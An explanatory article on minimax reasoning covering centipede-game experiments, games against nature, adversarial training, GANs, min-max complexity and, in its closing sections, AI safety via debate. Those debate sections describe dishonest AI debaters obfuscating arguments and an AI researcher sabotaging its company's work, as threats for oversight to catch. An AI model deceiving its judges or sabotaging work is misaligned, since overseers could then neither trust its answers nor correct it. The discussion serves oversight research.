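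The same people played two versions of the race to 100, a game of adding to a running total. Because it is zero-sum, generosity and beliefs about the opponent don't matter. When players could add 1 to 9, the second player could force a win by always moving to a multiple of ten, and in 57% of pairs someone was in control from 10 onwards. When they could add 1 to 10, only 13% of first players found the winning opening and kept control. Of the fifteen people who played both versions without a mistake, ten moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. They could clearly reason backwards, so they must have passed for some other reason.

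The difference between 26 of 26 Grandmasters and 0 of 16 is too large to be chance, and nobody has convincingly explained it. Playing the race games beforehand was not the cause, because among pairs who played the centipede game first, only 1.9% stopped at once. Levitt and colleagues suggest that their players were used to cooperating, since tournament players often agree draws or arrange to split prize money. One Grandmaster who reached the end said of his unseen opponent, "this man is my friend". But their suggestion doesn't explain why Spanish tournaments would be different.

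Even in Spain, the Grandmasters may not have made the most profitable choice by stopping at once. Eleven International and Federation Masters passed at the first move. Eight of their opponents stopped at the next move, and the other three games ended at move 3, so the eleven earned an average of about $5.80, compared with $4 for stopping at once, though the sample is tiny. Chess skill alone evidently does not determine how people play this game, and their expectations of each other seem to matter more.

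### Later experiments

Later studies mostly agree with McKelvey and Palfrey. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated their design over ten rounds and found that players moved towards stopping immediately somewhat faster than in the original. A review of experiments by Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2017) concluded that people often cooperate in the game except under extreme conditions, and that payoffs have the most influence on how much they cooperate.

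In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 192 participants at two Californian universities play six versions of a six-move centipede game. On a scale from 1 (stopping at the first move) to 7 (nobody stops), the games ended at 3.86 on average. This average does not measure cooperation alone, because the players' total payoff stayed constant in two of the versions, which made their interests completely opposed.

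Hu and colleagues also tested an idea that goes back to von Neumann, that choosing a complete plan in advance is equivalent to choosing move by move. Participants played each game in three ways:

- They decided at each turn as it came.
- They filled in a choice for all three of their turns in advance.
- They picked one of four options in advance, which were to stop at their first, second or third turn or never.

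The first two methods both gave an average of about 3.86, but the third gave 4.00. The difference is small but statistically significant. Standard game theory cannot explain it, because stopping at once is the only equilibrium outcome under all three methods.

Hu and colleagues explain the effect by what players expect from someone who chooses at random. Such a person stops at their first turn half the time when choosing between stopping and passing, but only a quarter of the time when choosing among four options. Anyone who thinks the other player might be choosing at random therefore has more reason to pass in the third method. This explanation correctly predicted the direction of the effect, but not which of the six versions would show the largest effect. A model that also allowed for players' own errors fitted the results better.

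## Can the adversary be something other than a player?

Every opponent so far has been a player with its own goals, but minimax requires only a first choice and a set of possible outcomes, from which it takes the worst. People also apply it to the weather, tampered images and arguments. These cases differ in whether anything is actually looking for the worst outcome.

### Nature

A farmer has to choose a crop before knowing whether the year will be dry or wet. The table gives the profit in thousands of dollars.

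| Crop | Dry year | Wet year | Lowest profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorghum | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Maize | 3 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proposed treating such decisions as games against nature. His maximin rule picks the option whose lowest score is highest, which here is sorghum. This is the minimax move in a two-ply tree where the weather moves second. In 1951 Leonard Savage suggested looking instead at regret, the gap between an option's score and the best score possible in that weather. His minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Sorghum's largest regret is 6, in a wet year, and maize's is 1, in a dry year, so the farmer plants maize.

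Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option Savage's rule selects. Suppose the farmer could also plant melons, which earn 11 in a dry year and lose 5 in a wet one. The largest regrets are now 7 for sorghum, 8 for maize and 15 for melons, so the rule now selects sorghum instead of maize. Maximin still selects sorghum, because melons have the lowest minimum of the three.

The usual objection to maximin is that nature is not hostile. In a game tree, MIN's reply depends on MAX's move, but the weather does not depend on which crop the farmer plants. If the chance of a wet year is *p*, maize earns 3 + 7*p* on average, which beats sorghum when *p* is above 1/7. Maximin would choose sorghum even if nine years in ten were wet. MIN in this calculation represents the farmer's ignorance, not a second optimiser. Maximin is still reasonable when the farmer knows nothing about the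 odds and a profit below 4 would mean losing the farm.

A Markov decision process is a standard model of planning in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities. Often a planner knows these probabilities only roughly, so a robust Markov decision process gives a range for them, and the planner assumes the worst case within it. If an action yields 10 or 0, and the chance of 10 is between 50% and 80%, the planner assumes 50% and values the action at 5. The calculation becomes the average at a chance node if the range shrinks to a single number, and minimax if it widens to cover everything from 0% to 100%.

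Backward induction can make this imaginary adversary too strong. Suppose a plan succeeds if a coin lands heads and then tails, and the coin's chance of heads is fixed somewhere between 40% and 60%. The plan succeeds at least 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. But backward induction works one step at a time, so it lets the adversary swap coins between tosses, giving heads a 40% chance on the first toss and tails a 40% chance on the second. The plan's success rate then drops to 16%, which no single coin in that range could produce.

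### Attacks on image classifiers

Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label. The usual defence is adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) writes as a min-max problem and traces back to Wald:

min over θ of the average over pictures of (max over δ of *L*(θ, picture + δ)).

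Here θ is the classifier's parameters, δ is a change to the picture within a fixed limit, and the loss *L* measures how wrong the classifier is. The learner adjusts θ to minimise the loss, and the attacker adjusts δ to maximise it.

This attacker is a real procedure that alters each training picture in several steps, each meant to increase the classifier's loss. The program then adjusts the classifier to do better on the altered picture. But the attack uses the classifier's own parameters and stays within the chosen limit, while an attacker in the real world may do neither. The resulting guarantee covers only changes that the attack model allows, and it holds only if the search finds the worst of them.

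The protection also has a drawback. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended classifiers with ordinary ones. The table gives averages for three of the four groups. In the first two, an attack may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, and in the third by up to 4.

| Image set | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
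| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column includes only classifiers for which Bunzel knew the accuracy of exactly the same type of network after ordinary training. A defended classifier gives up some accuracy on unaltered images for a better worst case, much as MAX gives up a chance of 9 points by playing A in the nine-leaf tree. The attack results come from a standard set of four attacks, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower.

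### Two networks in training

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the adversary has parameters of its own. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator, which turns random numbers into images, against a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is real. If *D* is the discriminator's estimate, the score is

average of log *D* over real images + average of log(1 − *D*) over generated images.

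The discriminator is trained to raise this score and the generator to lower it. If an image has probability density *p* among the real images and *q* among the generated ones, the discriminator's best estimate of the probability that it is real is *p*/(*p* + *q*). If the discriminator always gives its best estimate, the generator does best by reproducing the real distribution exactly. The discriminator then outputs ½ for every image, and the score is 2 log ½, or about −1.39.

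The proof assumes that the networks can represent any function and that the discriminator reaches its best reply before each change to the generator. In practice, training alternates between short rounds for each network. Goodfellow and colleagues also had the generator raise log *D* instead of lowering log(1 − *D*), because log(1 − *D*) barely responds when the discriminator rates an image as almost certainly fake. If the discriminator gives an image a 1% chance of being real, this change makes the push on the generator 99 times as strong. A GAN trained this way still contains two optimisers, but their goals are not exact opposites.

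### Why the order matters

A generator that moves second, against a fixed discriminator, does best by producing only the image the discriminator rates most likely to be real. If the discriminator moves second, it learns to reject that image, so the generator has to imitate the whole range of real images. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator may collapse onto a few images if it trains too long between updates to the discriminator.

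*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives a simple function for which the result depends on who chooses first. One player chooses a number *x* to make sin(*x* + *y*) small, and the other chooses *y* to make it large. If *x* is chosen first, the player choosing *y* can make the sum π/2, which gives a score of 1. If *y* is chosen first, the player choosing *x* can bring the score down to −1. No pair of fixed numbers is an equilibrium. If one player chooses at random, with every angle equally likely, the average score is 0 whatever the other does, as with the coin toss in matching pennies. But training normally produces a single network rather than a random choice among many.

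The order of the choices makes no difference when the score is convex in *x* (bowl-shaped or linear) and concave in *y* (dome-shaped or linear), provided both choices come from closed, bounded ranges. Von Neumann's theorem about mixed strategies is a special case, because the average score is linear in each player's probabilities. Scores computed by neural networks usually have neither shape.

Jin and colleagues therefore define the solution as a global minimax point, where *y* is the best reply to *x*, and *x* is the choice whose best reply leaves the lowest score. Finding one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as problems such as sudoku on grids of any size, for which nobody knows a fast method. Because training changes *x* and *y* in small steps, they also define a local minimax point, where no small change to *y* raises the score, and no small change to *x* lowers it once *y* has made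 its best small adjustment in reply.

Their example is −*x*² + 5*xy* − *y*², which is 0 when *x* and *y* are both 0. If *y* stays at 0, moving *x* to 0.1 lowers the score to −0.01, so the point is not an equilibrium. But if the second player responds by moving *y* to 0.1, the score rises to 0.03, so the first player does better to leave *x* at 0. The point is a local minimax point because the second player can respond. Some functions have no local minimax point.

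### Steps that spiral outwards

Training usually works by gradient descent-ascent, in which each player repeatedly takes a small step in whichever direction currently helps most. It can fail even on the score *xy*, where the first player wants a low score and the second a high one. The equilibrium is at *x* = 0, *y* = 0. With step size η, the simultaneous updates are

new *x* = *x* − η*y*, new *y* = *y* + η*x*.

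The squares of these add up to (1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²), because the terms in *xy* cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η², as *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 in 100 steps. If the steps were infinitely small, the players would circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance, according to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a tutorial on GANs.

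If the players take turns, their distance from the equilibrium stays bounded but does not shrink to zero. The average of the positions visited does approach the equilibrium, as the average strategy does in counterfactual regret minimisation. Averaging is less useful for neural networks, since a network made by averaging the parameters of two working networks may not work.

Shugart and Altschuler (2025) found in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* that the original method can converge if it occasionally steps backwards. An example run starts at *x* = 1, *y* = 0 with a step size of 0.1.

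1. The first player steps forwards and the second backwards. *x* stays at 1 and *y* becomes −0.1.
2. The first player steps backwards and the second forwards. *x* becomes 0.99 and *y* returns to 0.

Each pair of steps brings the players 1% closer to the equilibrium, so after 100 steps the distance is about 0.61. Shugart and Altschuler proved that schedules of this kind converge for convex-concave problems in general, a class that does not include typical neural networks.

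Another remedy is to change the score. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty when the discriminator's output changes steeply around an image. This flattens the discriminator, so it no longer pushes the generator away once the generator matches the real data. In tests on a set with 1,000 kinds of image, training broke down when the penalty covered only real images. When it covered generated images too, a standard GAN learned to produce 693 kinds, and a version whose discriminator compares real and generated images in pairs produced all 1,000. The mathematical guarantee for that version applies only if training starts close to the equilibrium.

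### How hard it is to find even a local solution

A program that minimises a score on its own can lower the score at every step. It then can't return to an earlier position, and it soon reaches a point where small changes barely help. With two opposed players, one player's improvement can undo the other's, so the pair can return to earlier positions in a loop.

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) shows how much harder this makes the problem. The paper studies points where neither player can gain more than a small amount by moving a short distance. Such points always exist if the distance is short enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution. Nobody knows a fast method for these hardest problems, which include finding an equilibrium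 in two-player games that are not zero-sum.

Their proof needed the range of values open to one player to depend on the other's choice, which is not the case in GANs or adversarial training. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem is still PPAD-hard when neither player's range depends on the other's choice. Both results leave open the remote possibility that every PPAD problem has a fast method. A few months later, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved a limit without assuming that PPAD problems are hard. They showed that if a method learns about the score only by measuring its value and slope at chosen points, the number of measurements it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. For minimisation alone, the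 number needed does not depend on the number of variables.

The problem is hard even when the score is simple. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved PPAD-hardness for scores made only of single variables and products of two variables, in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) studied the smallest case, in which each player controls one number, in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. There, the difficulty is in getting a very precise answer. For methods that use no randomness, the number of measurements needed in the worst case grows at least tenfold each time the allowed error shrinks a hundredfold.

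All these results concern the hardest functions that meet the conditions. The scores that arise in training may be much easier to solve, and the stable training reported by Huang and colleagues suggests that some are. But no general method can guarantee to find even a local solution quickly, whereas backward induction solves any finite game tree exactly in time proportional to the tree's size.

### Game trees as chains of claims

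The claim that MAX can force a win, like any guarantee in a game tree, is a chain of "there is a move such that, for every reply". Deciding whether such a chain is true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. There is no limit on how long the computer may take. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be quickly translated into it.

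A chain is in PSPACE because a depth-first search needs to store only the current line of moves. To see why every other problem in PSPACE translates into a chain, take a program with 1,000 bits of memory. Its memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so it may run for up to that many steps, too many for anyone to follow. Suppose one player claims that the program ends by answering "yes", and a second player disputes it.

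1. The first player names the state of the memory halfway through the run.
2. The second player picks the half of the run to dispute.
3. The first player names the state halfway through that half, and so on.

After 1,000 rounds only one step is left, and anyone can check it. If the claim is true, the first player wins by always naming the correct state. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever state the first player names, and the second player can pick it. The first player can therefore force a win exactly when the program answers "yes". Repeating "there is a halfway state such that, for either half" gives a chain of the same kind as a game tree, only 1,000 rounds long.

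Proving that the answer to a question in NP is yes takes only one move, with no reply from an opponent. To prove that a sudoku has a solution, for example, someone writes the solution down and a judge checks it.

### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using this idea to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The agents train by self-play on this zero-sum game. If both play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE, whereas judging answers directly works only for questions in NP. In a first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two agents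 competed to convince it by choosing which pixels it saw, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

In chess, MIN only makes things harder for MAX, but in debate a third party benefits from the conflict because each agent gains by exposing the other's errors. Debate therefore depends on the second optimiser being real and able to find those errors.

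In the halfway game, an honest player has to know the correct state in the middle of an enormous computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side needs only modest computation, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes one of them. One agent works through a computation that involves chance, giving the probability of each next result. The other accepts each probability or stops and calls it wrong, and the judge then checks only the disputed one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge may need to read very little of a debate, since the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

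These debates require the honest side to write out a complete argument that a person could check. Debates that break a question into smaller ones give a dishonest agent another way to win. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that the agent can split an easy question into parts nobody can solve. Both agents may know that the argument has a flaw, but the honest one can't point to it. In the paper's solution, one agent, the prover, splits the question into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, only gives each claim a probability. The prover then chooses which claim to examine further. An honest estimator can win against any incorrect argument. A correct argument is certain to succeed only if it is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities do not change its conclusion.

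Even a perfect set of rules works only if training produces agents that play well. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI researcher from sabotaging its company's work:

- The system has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game makes it mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest once in use.
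- The setting can tolerate some errors.

Self-play could undermine the first of these claims, because two copies of one system may miss the same false statement, as copies of KataGo missed the danger to ring-shaped groups in Go.

Experiments can remove the second agent to test whether it helps. In a set-up called consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer and replies to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Both human and AI judges were less accurate with one adviser than with two opposed ones. When the advisers were people, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

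Later results depend on who is judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges, using questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. On related topics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper presents as evidence that the benefit carries over. But the paper's test of this second rise gave a *p*-value of 1.0, so it could easily be chance. For AI judges weaker than the debaters, debate's effect on accuracy ranged from a significant improvement to a loss.

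*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about weak AI judges, but for a narrower task, scoring a stronger model's answers so the scores can be used in training. It also describes a 2025 comparison by Engels and colleagues of four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. For a given gap in strength, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four contests as the gap grew.
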